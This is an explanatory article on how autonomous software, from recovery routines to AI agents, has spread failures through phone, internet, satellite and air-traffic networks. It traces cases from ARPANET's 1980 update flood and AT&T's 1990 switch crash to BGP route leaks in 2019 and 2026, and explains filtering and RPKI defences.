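# Cascading failures in communication and satellite networks caused by autonomous software

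## What autonomous software does in networks, and how phones, satellites and air traffic depend on each other

A communication network is a set of machines that pass data to one another over cables, radio and satellite links. Software runs most of it. When a fiber line breaks, for example, a program finds another path for the traffic. That program is autonomous software, which means any software that changes the state of a system without a person approving each change. The term includes both a recovery routine of a few lines and an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that plans and carries out steps with tools.

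Networks of today's size could not run without autonomous software, but software that repairs faults at machine speed can also spread them just as quickly. Since 1980 it has brought down telephone networks, internet routes, satellite services and air traffic systems, often through a cascade, a failure in which each part that fails makes further parts fail.

Simple software caused almost all of these cascades. Few documented outages involve AI agents, and as of early December 2026 no official inquiry has traced a national outage to one. People suspect AI more often than this record justifies. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on November 12, 2026, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, grounded departing flights nationwide. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford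 said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*. Bedford later blamed the grounding on a bad router installation. The evidence that an AI agent could bring down a national network therefore comes from tests and older failures.

### The control plane and the traffic it directs

Engineers separate the part of a network that carries traffic from the part that decides where traffic goes. Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, a reference document on terminology, call the part that carries traffic the forwarding plane. It takes each packet, a small parcel of data, looks up the destination in a table, and sends the packet on or drops it. The control plane works out paths from the layout of the network and sends them to the devices to fill in their tables.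 Operators monitor and configure equipment through a third part, the management plane. It changes the forwarding rules only occasionally, but it may set all of them at once.

This division between forwarding and control explains why some small errors do so much damage. When one device stops forwarding, the traffic crossing it is lost until the control plane reroutes it. But if the control plane computes a wrong path, thousands of working devices follow it, and no hardware failure alarm goes off.

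### How BGP announces and withdraws a prefix

The internet consists of separately run networks with no central control plane. APNIC, the registry for internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, counted about 77,900 of them in January 2026 in its annual review, *BGP in 2025* (2026). Each is called an autonomous system, a term unrelated to autonomous software. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the standard for the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), defines an autonomous system as a set of routers under a single technical administration. Networks use BGP to exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach. They announce or withdraw addresses in whole blocks called prefixes. In January 2026 the global routing table held about 1,050,000 prefixes for IPv4, the older of the two address formats in use.

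Suppose a hospital's network holds the prefix 203.0.113.0/24, a block of 256 addresses. It connects to two providers, North and South, which also connect to each other. The hospital announces its prefix to both, which gives South a direct path. North also announces to South that it can reach the hospital, and South stores this longer path as a backup. Then a digger cuts the line between the hospital and South, and the BGP session on that line closes. South's routing software automatically drops the direct path and sends the hospital's traffic through North. Most users notice nothing.

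Now suppose the lines are fine, but a faulty program at the hospital withdraws the prefix from both providers. Each provider may briefly try a stored path through the other, but those paths depend on the same withdrawn announcement and soon disappear. Both providers then send withdrawals to their own neighbors. Nobody outside can reach the hospital's servers, even though the servers are running and every cable is intact.

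Rekhter and colleagues list three ways to take a route out of service. A router can send an explicit withdrawal message, or it can announce a replacement route for the same prefix, which overwrites the old one. Theouter connection between two routers can also close, which removes every route they had announced to each other. Closed connections matter most for cascades, because when a router crashes, or merely drops its connections for safety, all its routes are removed and its neighbors have to recompute them at once.

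That recomputation takes processing time, so a router can handle only a limited number of updates in a given period. When updates arrive faster than that, according to APNIC, they may queue up, and the router then passes on outdated information about the network's layout. If the queue overflows and the router drops updates, BGP does not replace them, because it has no periodic refresh. The router may keep advertising "ghost" routes to unreachable destinations, or help form a loop in which packets circle until they expire. The circling packets can fill the links and cause more outages, which produce more updates. BGP has no built-in mechanism to limit this behavior and could well amplify it.

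### From fixed routines to AI agents

The oldest kind of autonomous software is the fixed recovery routine, which takes a set action when a set condition holds. In February 2024, an error in an update to AT&T's US mobile network triggered one such routine, an automatic "protect mode" that disconnected every device. According to TechRadar's *The FCC reveals what was behind the AT&T outage*, which reports the findings of the US communications regulator, the outage affected 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls.

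Scripts that push configuration are a little more elaborate. A script sends a prepared change to one router or to a thousand, and the simplest scripts do not check the result before continuing. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this open-loop automation in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*. A closed-loop system measures the result and adjusts accordingly. Their example of a controller with limited authority is Google's B4, which calculates how to spread traffic over the company's own long-distance links and makes the changes itself within set bounds.

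AI agents are the newest addition. Most of the language-model systems that Zhang and colleagues survey draft a diagnosis or configuration change and leave any action to a person or a conventional controller. Some make changes themselves. Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes a live system in which one agent forecasts crowds at public events and another reallocates network resources or adjusts configurations to handle them.

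The telecom industry grades all this on a scale from 0 to 5, which the trade association TM Forum drew up. The table in TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019) divides the work of running a network into execution, awareness, analysis, decision and intent (the goal that the rest serves), and assigns each to people, to systems or to both:

- At level 0, people make every decision and carry out every change. The system only helps them monitor.
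- At level 1, software executes repetitive subtasks that people configured in advance. People still do the watching, analyzing and deciding.
- At level 2, software carries out the changes and can run a closed loop for particular pieces of equipment, but decisions remain with people.
- At level 3, people and software share the analysis and the decision. Software adjusts parts of the network as conditions change, under human oversight.
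- At level 4, software analyzes and decides, including in situations that span several parts of the network. People still have a share in setting the goal.
- At level 5, software does everything, intent included, across all services and for the whole life of the network.

The big step is from level 3 to level 4. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes it as a shift from processes that humans define to decisions that the network makes. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* cautions that a level 4 network still has an operations team. Few operators claim to have reached level 4. In a survey for IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% reported being there, and 22% of executives expected to reach it within three years.

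Zhang and colleagues object to using a single number, because different parts of one operator's network advance at different rates and because sophisticated reasoning is separate from the authority to act. A language-model assistant may weigh evidence from many sources and still have no power to change anything. AT&T's protect mode involved no sophisticated reasoning, yet it had the power to disconnect the whole country. The levels describe who decides but not how far a bad decision can spread, which matters more for cascades.

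A high autonomy level does not mean that the software can be trusted with the control it has. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," TM Forum's Guy Lupo told the trade outlet TelecomTV. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* cites a survey in which 72% of operators believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence.

### Who depends on whom

Mobile networks depend on satellites for the time. Many 5G networks take turns sending and receiving on the same frequency, so neighboring base stations must switch together, or one station's signal drowns out the phone signals that another is receiving. Stations must stay within about 1.5 millionths of a second of a common reference, which usually comes from GPS or similar satellite systems. When Turk Telecom was building its 5G network, GPS interference from the war in Syria threatened its timing,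 and the company adopted a system that distributes time without satellites, according to The Mobile Network's *Timing it right*. A good local clock can keep time for a while without satellites, so the harm from a wider loss depends partly on how long it lasts. The US standards institute NIST judged that the effect of a long, widespread GPS outage on mobile networks "would likely be staggering". The RNT Foundation, which campaigns against reliance on GPS for timing, quotes this judgment in *The impact of a long lasting, widespread GPS outage* (2021) and takes "long lasting" to mean 24 hours.

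Air traffic controllers depend on telecom lines owned by outside companies to receive radar pictures and radio calls, often from distant sites. In September 2025, a data service from the phone company Frontier failed, stopping flights at both of Dallas's main airports for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* quotes an American Airlines executive who, citing the FAA, described two cut fiber cables, one on the main data path and one on the backup. The FAA also faulted its contractor L3Harris for not making sure the backup arrangements worked. American alone canceled more than 530 flights that day.

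Satellite internet constellations depend on software on the ground. Each satellite is mostly a relay, and programs on Earth assign users to satellites and connect them to the rest of the internet. On July 24, 2025, SpaceX's Starlink service went down around the world for about two and a half hours, although its satellites were in orbit and working. The company blamed a failure of internal software services that operate its core network.

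Finally, engineers need the network to repair it. When the Canadian operator Rogers lost its core network in July 2022, its staff lost their remote connection to the equipment they had to fix, because that connection ran over the same core. Many could not phone each other either, since they were Rogers customers. The usual remedy is out-of-band management, which gives engineers a separate path to the equipment when the main network is down.

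These dependencies run in a circle, from phones to satellites to ground software to internet routes and back to the people with the phones. A fault may not travel all the way round, because local clocks, backup lines and manual procedures can stop it. The Dallas case shows why these safeguards need to be checked.

### Cascade, common-mode failure or coincidence

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 is an example of a cascade. According to the company's preliminary report, as summarized by IBTimes UK, the outage stemmed from a software defect that had gone unnoticed in Microsoft's networking gateway servers since July. About 14% of server capacity was already unavailable for an unrelated reason when a routine switchover in Teams, the company's meeting software, sent extra traffic to the servers. Some stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining servers, and those began to stop responding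 too. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive.

Each server failure makes the next more likely, unless the system sheds some of the load, because the surviving servers take on the extra work. If a fraction *f* of equal servers fails and the survivors share the whole load evenly, each survivor carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its former load. Losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to each survivor's load, and losing half doubles it.

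The same outage was partly a common-mode failure, in which a main system and its backup fail from the same cause. Spare servers protect well against a broken power supply, because power supplies seldom break together, but poorly against a defect in software that all the servers run. The 2025 Dallas outage resembles a common-mode failure but may not be one, because the published accounts describe two cut cables and do not give a single cause for both.

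Outages can also happen close together without one causing another. In October 2025 a bug in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, and the efforts to repair it took down every service in Amazon's Northern Virginia region that relied on DynamoDB for 15 hours. Just over a week later, Microsoft's Azure cloud failed. CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder* attributes that failure to an inadvertent configuration change in Microsoft's own content delivery network. Nothing in the two companies' explanations connects the failures.

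It is less clear whether the outages in the week of November 12, 2026 were connected. They affected Microsoft, the FAA, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial* reports that officials said the incidents were independent, but a business professor it interviewed thought a coincidence close to impossible. Senator Mark Warner took a position between these views, suggesting that AI tools now find software flaws so fast that organizations must patch many systems at once, and that the rush causes failures. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected that this had happened at the NSA, according to comments reported by the Financial Times and cited in Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

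If Warner is right, the outages shared an underlying pressure but did not cause one another, so they would still not be a cascade. His theory fits the NSA case, the only one with a public link to AI according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found in October with heavy AI assistance. The theory fits the better-documented cases poorly. Microsoft's defect dates from July, before the autumn rush, and the FAA's trouble began with a router installation during a long-planned upgrade. Calling that week's outages a cascade would require evidence of how one failure set off the next, and nobody has published any.

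## 1980 to 1991: routers and telephone switches that spread their own faults

Engineers did trace how one failure set off the next in two much older outages. In October 1980, ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, became unusable for several hours. In January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network failed to connect about half its calls for nine hours. Both outages began with a small hardware fault, and software meant to help the network recover then spread the trouble to machines that had been working.

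### ARPANET, October 27, 1980

ARPANET's routers were small computers called IMPs, short for interface message processors. Every IMP sent out a routing update at least once a minute, listing its working neighbors and the average delay on the line to each. Any IMP that received a new update sent it on to all its neighbors. This process, called flooding, usually carried an update to every IMP in about a tenth of a second. Rosen (1981), who worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran the network, describes the system and its collapse in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*.

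Flooding only works if each IMP can recognize an old update and discard it. Otherwise copies circulate forever. Every update therefore had a sequence number from 0 to 63, the range that fits in six bits. After 63 the count went back to 0, so the larger number was not always the newer one. The IMPs in effect treated the numbers as positions on a clock face with 64 marks, and an update counted as newer if it was no more than half a turn ahead. Formally, update *n* was newer than update *m* if either of these held:

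- *n* > *m* and *n* − *m* ≤ 32
- *n* < *m* and *m* − *n* > 32

On October 27, three updates from a single machine, IMP 50, were circulating at once, with the numbers 8, 40 and 44. The rule gives these results:

- 44 is newer than 40, because it is larger by 4.
- 40 is newer than 8, because it is larger by exactly 32, which the first condition just allows.
- 8 is newer than 44, because it is smaller by 36, which satisfies the second condition.

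Going forward around the clock face, 40 is 32 steps from 8, 44 is 4 steps from 40, and 8 is 28 steps from 44, which makes a full turn of 64 steps. An IMP that had stored update 8 would accept 40 as newer, then 44, then 8 again, and send each "new" update to all its neighbors. When engineers examined the IMPs' memory, they found it full of waiting updates in the order 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44.

Normally these three updates could not have existed together. An IMP could create at most a dozen updates a minute, so it needed two or three minutes to get from 8 to 40, and by then update 8 should have been long gone. Rosen concluded that there had probably been only one real update, 44, which faulty hardware had corrupted twice. The three updates were identical apart from their numbers, and dropping bits from 44 produces the other two. In binary, 44 is 101100. If the rightmost 1 drops out, it becomes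 101000, or 40. If the leading 1 then drops out too, it becomes 001000, or 8. IMP 50 had been malfunctioning just before the outage, and its neighbor, IMP 29, was dropping bits.

A recovery routine probably sent out the corrupted numbers. If an IMP sent an update and did not see it come back from the neighbor within about a tenth of a second, it sent the update again. To save memory, it rebuilt the message from its tables instead of keeping a copy. A checksum, a number computed from the data to reveal errors, protected messages in transit, but the IMPs did not recheck their tables before each use. If a table had lost a bit, the error could therefore go out in a new message that looked valid. The hardware could check for lost bits, but the operators had turned the check off because it raised too many false alarms, and each alarm stopped the machine until someone went to restart it.

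A second protective routine made things worse. Neighboring IMPs tested the line between them by exchanging short greetings, and marked the line as dead if the greetings stopped. Because their memory was full of updates, the IMPs had no room to receive greetings, so they shut down working lines. This was self-isolation, in which a device or site disconnects itself because it detects something wrong. Engineers who dialed into the machines by telephone found most of them running but cut off from one another.

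Restarting a few IMPs did not help, because their neighbors sent them the three updates again as soon as they rejoined the network. Restarting every IMP at the same time would have ended the flood, but the engineers had no quick way to do that. Within an hour they had worked out a simpler fix, a patch that made each IMP ignore updates from IMP 50, which was off the network anyway. Sending a patch to every IMP normally took minutes, but during the outage it could take three or four hours, because most IMPs were unattended and the operators could control them only through ARPANET itself. Rogers's engineers had the same problem in 2022, when they needed the failed network to control its equipment.

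Rosen's team decided to fix the problem permanently by changing "≤ 32" to "< 32" in the first condition. Update 40 then no longer counts as newer than 8, so an IMP that holds 8 rejects both of the others and the flood dies out. The change does not remove every possible loop. Among updates 0, 22 and 43, 22 would still replace 0, 43 would replace 22, and 0 would replace 43. Rosen acknowledged that related problems could arise, and he thought the trouble went beyond routing. The designers had limited how often an IMP could create updates, but this flood consisted of old updates recirculating. He wanted a general alarm that would detect when any high-priority program was using too much of a machine and put the machine into a state from which operators could reload it remotely. A message flood also hit the US air traffic network in 2026.

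### AT&T, January 15, 1990

AT&T's long-distance network ran on 114 large computerized 4ESS switches. They set up calls by exchanging messages over a separate data network, Signaling System 7 (SS7), which did roughly the job that a control plane does for the internet. In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into all of them, partly so they could reach a backup signaling network faster if the main one had problems.

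AT&T's official report, which Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, posted to an online telecom forum, gives the sequence of events:

1. At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and began a routine reset of four to six seconds. It asked the switches connected to it to send no new calls, and they marked it as out of service.
2. The New York switch finished its reset and began sending out calls again. In each neighboring switch, a processor that handled signaling received the first call message and started to change its record to show that New York was back.
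3. For several seconds, a software defect left this processor vulnerable. If two call messages from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data, and the switch took the processor out of service to reset it.
4. A duplicate processor took over. It had the same defect, and when another closely spaced pair of messages arrived, it went out of service too. The switch was now cut off from the signaling network.

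When that switch recovered, it sent out its own calls, which disrupted its neighbors the same way New York's calls had disrupted it. The old software might have prevented this. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* includes an explanation that AT&T's Larry Seese gave to a trade magazine. He said that a recovering switch used to send an explicit message that it was working again, and the receiving switch double-checked. In the new version, the first call announced the recovery, which saved time.

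The defect was one misplaced statement in a program in the language C. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, gives an outline of the code, which comes down to this:

```
switch (type of message) {
  case call message:
    if (sender is marked out of service) {
      if (write buffer is empty)
        mark sender as in service
      else
        break
    }
    process the message and set pointers
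    break
}
handle optional parameters
```

In C, a "switch" statement, which is unrelated to telephone switches, chooses among several actions. The command "break" exits the whole switch statement or a loop, never just an "if". The programmer apparently expected it to leave only the "if" and continue with the next step. When a second message arrived while the processor was still busy with the first, the buffer was not empty, so the program reached the first "break". It skipped the step that processes the message and sets the pointers, which tell the program where its data is, and went straight to the last line, where it overwrote data that the telephone switch needed. Error-checking software detected the damage and started the reset.

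AT&T said it had tested the software rigorously and that nobody could have predicted the combination of events. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, an application note promoting a software-testing tool, disputes this, arguing that tests which ran every branch of the program would very likely have exposed the mistake, provided the testers checked the results. Despite the note's commercial purpose, its argument is reasonable. The timing that triggered the crash was rare, but the faulty branch was a few lines of ordinary code that a test could have forced the program to run.

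There were fewer calls that day than on a normal Monday, so heavy traffic did not cause the collapse. Standard recovery procedures failed, and AT&T's engineers had to work out what was happening from the messages passing between switches. They stabilized the network by suspending signaling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors. Burke also credits the drop in calls late in the evening. The last link was clear at 11:30 p.m. On Tuesday AT&T restored the switches' previous program. Its engineers then reproduced the fault in a laboratory and corrected it.

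The nine hours and the 114 switches are well established, but the number of blocked calls is not. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported in the New York Times that about half of long-distance calls did not connect. Burke puts the number of blocked calls at over 50 million, a white paper in the National Research Council's *The Unpredictable Certainty* (1997) at 65 million, and Sterling, in *Crashing The System*, at about 70 million. These totals look too high. The network carried about 80 million calls a day according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), or 115 million according to Burke. Half of a full day's calls would be only 40 to 58 million, and the outage lasted only nine hours. The estimates may count repeated attempts by the same callers.

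### The signaling failures of 1991

Local telephone companies were installing SS7 too, and in the summer of 1991 it failed in several cities. On June 26, 5 million Bell Atlantic customers in and around Washington lost service for eight hours, and 3 million Pacific Bell customers in Los Angeles lost it for three. Pittsburgh and San Francisco lost service on July 1, San Francisco for only four minutes, and Pittsburgh failed again the next day. The equipment came from DSC Communications, a Texas manufacturer. According to Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991), DSC traced the outages to one of its programmers, who had typed a 6 instead of a D in a 23-character patch meant to correct an earlier mistake.

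The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, found that the companies had made the outages worse by not sharing information. Pacific Bell had already suffered a failure on June 10, but key operations staff at Bell Atlantic apparently did not know about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*. The FCC planned to make local companies notify one another of problems. It also saw virtually no evidence that the phone system as a whole was becoming less reliable.

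In September a power failure at an AT&T switching center in New York cut the FAA's links to radar sites and radio channels, and airlines canceled or delayed 1,174 flights. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported that the FCC then prepared to ask companies for safeguards to stop a failure in one part of the network from spreading to others. In December the FCC set up an advisory Network Reliability Council of industry leaders, regulators and users. From April 1992 telephone companies had to tell the FCC about any outage affecting at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more, and send a full written report within 30 days.

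Until then nobody had known how common large outages were. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed telephone companies to find out. Its *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993) counted 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that each affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes. Software problems caused about 20% of the outages, but those outages accounted for 53% of the customers affected. A single software outage in 1990, almost certainly AT&T's, affected 21.7 million customers. Without it, software's share of affected customers falls to about 32%, still well above its share of outages.

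### Why identical spares did not help

AT&T had designed its network so that no single switch could bring it down. Switches monitored one another, and every signaling processor had a duplicate. If each of two processors fails on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same day only once in a million days. That calculation doesn't hold when the same fault can disable both, which is called a common-mode failure. AT&T's network was vulnerable to one in 1990 because all 114 switches ran the same faulty program.

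Recovery software was a weak point in later years too. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at NIST, studied the outages that companies reported to the FCC from April 1992 to March 1994. Of 44 software failures, 31 happened while the software was in recovery mode. But about half the software in a telephone switch was there to detect and correct errors, and software failures caused only 2% of all downtime, measured as customers affected times minutes lost. Kuhn concluded that recovery software was worth its added complexity.

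But the two years Kuhn studied did not include a failure like AT&T's. If the outage that affected 21.7 million customers was AT&T's and lasted nine hours for all of them, it amounted to about 11.7 billion customer-minutes, about 33 times the total from all the software failures Kuhn counted. A recovery routine can prevent many small outages and still cause a rare one that is larger than all of them combined.

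Engineers had to rethink what redundancy could do. *Public network integrity*, a paper on the run of massive failures, asked "What went wrong with our thinking?" More switches running the same program would not have prevented AT&T's 1990 failure. But some of the company's traffic still used SS6, an older signaling system with different software, and Wohlstetter notes in *Gigabits, Gateways, and Gatekeepers* that this traffic survived.

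## 1997 to 2026: wrong routes that spread across the internet, and the checks added against them

Routers from every manufacturer follow the same protocol, BGP. When one network announces a path it should not, other networks can accept the announcement and pass it on, even if every router is working correctly. A variety of software saved some of AT&T's traffic, but it does not protect the internet against a wrong route.

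A hijack occurs when a network announces someone else's addresses as its own, whether on purpose or by mistake. In a route leak, the announced path exists, but a network has passed it to neighbors that should not have received it. In both cases, traffic flows to a network that may be unable to deliver it.

### Why BGP accepts a false route

Each BGP announcement includes an AS path, a list of the networks on the way to the prefix. Unless the operator has added filters, a router accepts a neighbor's announcement without checking it and passes it on to its other neighbors. CircleID calls this transitive trust, and it depends heavily on each provider checking its own customers' announcements.

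*BGP Role model*, by Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang, explains that what a network should announce depends on who pays whom. Customers pay a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while peers usually exchange traffic for free. A network may send its customers every route it knows, but it should send its providers and peers only its own prefixes and those of its customers. Many route leaks happen when a network takes a route from one provider and announces it to another. The network is then offering to carry traffic between two larger networks, unpaid and often without the capacity.

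A wrong route can also beat a correct one, because routers always choose the most specific prefix that matches. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, announces the prefix 104.20.0.0/20. The number after the slash gives how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed. A /20 leaves 12 bits free, so it contains 2¹² = 4,096 addresses, from 104.20.0.0 to 104.20.15.255. Suppose another network announces the two halves of that block:

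- 104.20.0.0/21, which runs from 104.20.0.0 to 104.20.7.255
- 104.20.8.0/21, which runs from 104.20.8.0 to 104.20.15.255

A packet for 104.20.5.9 matches both the /20 and the first /21, and the router sends it toward the /21. Routers compare path lengths only between announcements of the same prefix, so the router would choose the /21 even if that path crossed ten networks and the router were connected directly to Cloudflare.

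### 1997 and 2008: networks that claimed other people's addresses

On April 25, 1997, a customer sent about 23,000 routes to a router in network 7007, which belonged to a small US internet company. Bono (1997), in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, admits that the company had no filter on that connection. For reasons he could not explain, the router broke the routes into smaller blocks and erased their AS paths. It then sent out more than 73,000 routes, which made network 7007 appear to be the source of addresses all over the internet.

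An alarm set to go off above 45,000 routes alerted the staff, who cut the BGP session with their provider, Sprint, within 15 minutes. Half an hour later they unplugged everything. Sprint could still see the false routes because other networks' routers kept passing them around. Nearly two hours after the unplugging, Sprint's technicians said they could not clear the routes because they "just keep appearing again". Some remained until about 7 p.m.

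Pakistan Telecom caused comparable damage with only one prefix. On February 24, 2008, it tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing 208.65.153.0/24, which contained the website's addresses. YouTube was announcing the larger block 208.65.152.0/22. Pakistan Telecom's provider, PCCW Global, passed the smaller block on without checking it. *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, Europe's internet address registry, shows that the route finished spreading in about two minutes.

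YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. It first announced the same /24, which recovered only some of the traffic because routers now had two routes to the same prefix and chose between them by comparing paths. Eleven minutes later it announced the two halves of the /24. Routers everywhere should have preferred these smaller blocks, but many networks refuse blocks that small, and the new routes reached only 21 of the routers that RIPE NCC was watching, compared with 105 for the /24. The hijack ended after two and a quarter hours, when PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes.

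### June 24, 2019: an optimizer, its customer and Verizon

In 2019 software created the false routes as part of its normal operation. DQE Communications, a small provider in Pennsylvania, used a route optimizer made by Noction. The program split prefixes into smaller blocks so that DQE could send traffic for each block over a different link. According to Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*, it split 104.20.0.0/20 into the two /21s in the example above. These extra routes are harmless as long as they stay inside the network.

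DQE announced them to a customer, the metals manufacturer Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny passed them to its other provider, Verizon, and Verizon spread them around the world. Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, reconstructed the path from archived routing data. A packet for Cloudflare that entered Verizon's network had to travel this way:

Verizon → Allegheny → DQE → Level 3 → Cloudflare

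Every link on that path existed, but Allegheny's connection was not built to carry much of the world's Cloudflare traffic. The leak lasted from 10:34:25 to 12:38:54 UTC. Levy found at least 101 leaked Cloudflare routes, and about 2,400 networks were affected, according to a count made during the event. At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic, although its servers were working normally. The leak also affected Amazon's services.

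Cloudflare could not withdraw the routes itself, because other companies were announcing them. Its engineers tried to reach DQE and Verizon by phone and email early in the morning, US time. DQE eventually helped, and the leak ended when it stopped sending the optimized routes to Allegheny. Verizon had still not replied more than eight hours after the incident.

Cloudflare attributed Verizon's lack of filters to "sloppiness or laziness". According to btw.media, Noction agreed that its product had generated the routes, but defended the practice as common and pointed to poor filtering at all three networks. The site also cites Qrator Labs, routing analysts who thought the leak began when the session between Allegheny and Verizon came back up without Allegheny's filters. None of the three networks published its configuration or logs, so the trigger remains unconfirmed.

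Verizon had the best chance to stop the leak, since it knew that Allegheny was a customer and not a route to Cloudflare. But the optimizer made the leak much more harmful, because routers choose a more specific route, such as a /21, even when its path is longer. If Allegheny had leaked Cloudflare's ordinary /20, many routers would have kept using the shorter paths they already had.

Three of the largest networks, Telia, NTT and AT&T, kept the leak out with a simple filter. The largest networks all connect directly to one another, so a route that one of them offers to another should never pass through a third. The leaked path included Level 3, so the filter rejected it.

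The headline of *BGP super-blunder*, a press report republished by the Internet Society, includes the words "cascading catastrophic failure". Strictly speaking, the spread of the routes was not a cascade, because the routers that passed them on were working correctly with false information.

### January 22, 2026: a deletion that loosened a rule

Seven years later Cloudflare caused a leak of its own. It had been sending some traffic for its data center in Bogotá through Miami, and new infrastructure had made this unnecessary. Engineers therefore wanted the Miami router to stop announcing the Bogotá prefixes. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, give the sequence in UTC:

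- 19:52: Cloudflare merges the change into the code that its network automation uses.
- 20:25: The automation runs on one router in Miami, and the leak begins.
- 20:40: The network team starts investigating.
- 20:50: An operator reverses the change by hand and pauses the automation on that router. The leak ends.
- 21:47: Cloudflare removes the change from the code.

The change deleted a list of Bogotá prefixes from the router's export policies, the rules that determine which routes it announces to other networks. In the affected rules, the list was one of two conditions:

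```
Before: if the route is internal AND on the Bogotá list, announce it
After:  if the route is internal, announce it
```

Removing the list was supposed to stop the router from announcing anything under this rule. Instead, the rule stayed in force with only its looser condition.

That condition matched far more routes than the word "internal" suggests. In the Juniper operating system that Cloudflare uses, the word covers any route that is not external in type, including every route that one Cloudflare router has learned from another, even if the addresses belong to another company. Cloudflare's routers share routes from outside networks such as Meta with one another. The Miami router had learned Meta's routes this way, so they met the condition, and the router announced them to Cloudflare's providers and peers. One archived path runs from Meta through Cloudflare to Lumen. Meta was Cloudflare's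 peer and Lumen its provider, so Cloudflare should never have passed routes from one to the other.

Traffic meant for other companies then flowed into Miami. It congested the link between Miami and Atlanta, which delayed or dropped some traffic for Cloudflare's customers. Firewall filters discarded traffic not meant for Cloudflare or its customers, which peaked at about 12 gigabits per second. The incident involved only IPv6, the newer address format.

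The leak lasted 25 minutes, compared with two hours in 2019. An obvious reason is that Cloudflare controlled the faulty router this time. Pausing the automation also mattered, because the bad change stayed in the code for almost another hour and another run could have put it back on the router.

Cloudflare's account is the main source for what happened inside its network, though anyone can check the leaked paths in public archives. Engineers on the mailing list thread *When it even happens to the best of us* (Petach, 2026) praised Cloudflare's account as a model report. One noted that companies in regulated markets often admit only that an outage occurred.

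### Limits and lists

The crudest check is a limit on how many prefixes a router will accept from one neighbor. If the neighbor sends more, the router closes the session. In 2019, Allegheny offered Verizon routes to thousands of networks, though Levy found only one prefix registered to Allegheny. A limit of a few dozen prefixes would have ended the leak at once.

It is less clear whether a limit would have worked in January 2026. Cloudflare has a large network with many prefixes of its own, so its neighbors have to set high limits, and the company has not published the number of routes it leaked. A limit also applies only to the number of routes, not to whether they are correct, so it would not have stopped Pakistan Telecom's single prefix. When a limit takes effect, the good routes disappear along with the bad, which caused a national outage at the Australian operator Optus in 2023.

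Providers can filter more selectively by using the Internet Routing Registry, a set of public databases where networks record their prefixes and customers. A provider uses these entries to build a list of what each customer may announce. The entry that covered both DQE and Allegheny did not include Cloudflare, so a filter built from it would have stopped the 2019 leak at Verizon. A similar filter on Lumen's session with Cloudflare should also have rejected Meta's prefixes in 2026, provided that Cloudflare's entries did not list Meta as a customer. Lumen passed Meta's routes on, so any filter it had did not catch them. The accuracy of these filters depends on networks keeping their entries up to date.

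### Origin validation with RPKI

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) replaces these voluntary entries with signed records. The holder of a block of addresses states which network may announce it and how small the announced pieces may be. A router that checks an announcement gets one of three results:

- Valid: a record covers the prefix, the right network is the origin, and the prefix is no longer than the record allows.
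- Invalid: at least one record covers the prefix, but none of them allows this announcement.
- Unknown: no record covers the prefix.

Cloudflare's RPKI records allowed no prefix longer than a /20, so the /21s of June 2019 were invalid even though they named Cloudflare as the origin. AT&T was already rejecting invalid routes from its peers, which gave it a second protection besides its path filter, but Verizon was not. RPKI would also have caught Pakistan Telecom's route, which had the wrong origin for YouTube's addresses.

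The January 2026 leak would have passed origin validation. Cloudflare passed on Meta's prefixes intact, with Meta correctly named as the origin, and origin validation does not examine the rest of the path. Hijackers can exploit the same gap by inventing a path that ends in a plausible origin. *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* (Herdes, Walters and Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 hijack in which the path to an address block of the French company Orange ended in one of Orange's own unused network numbers.

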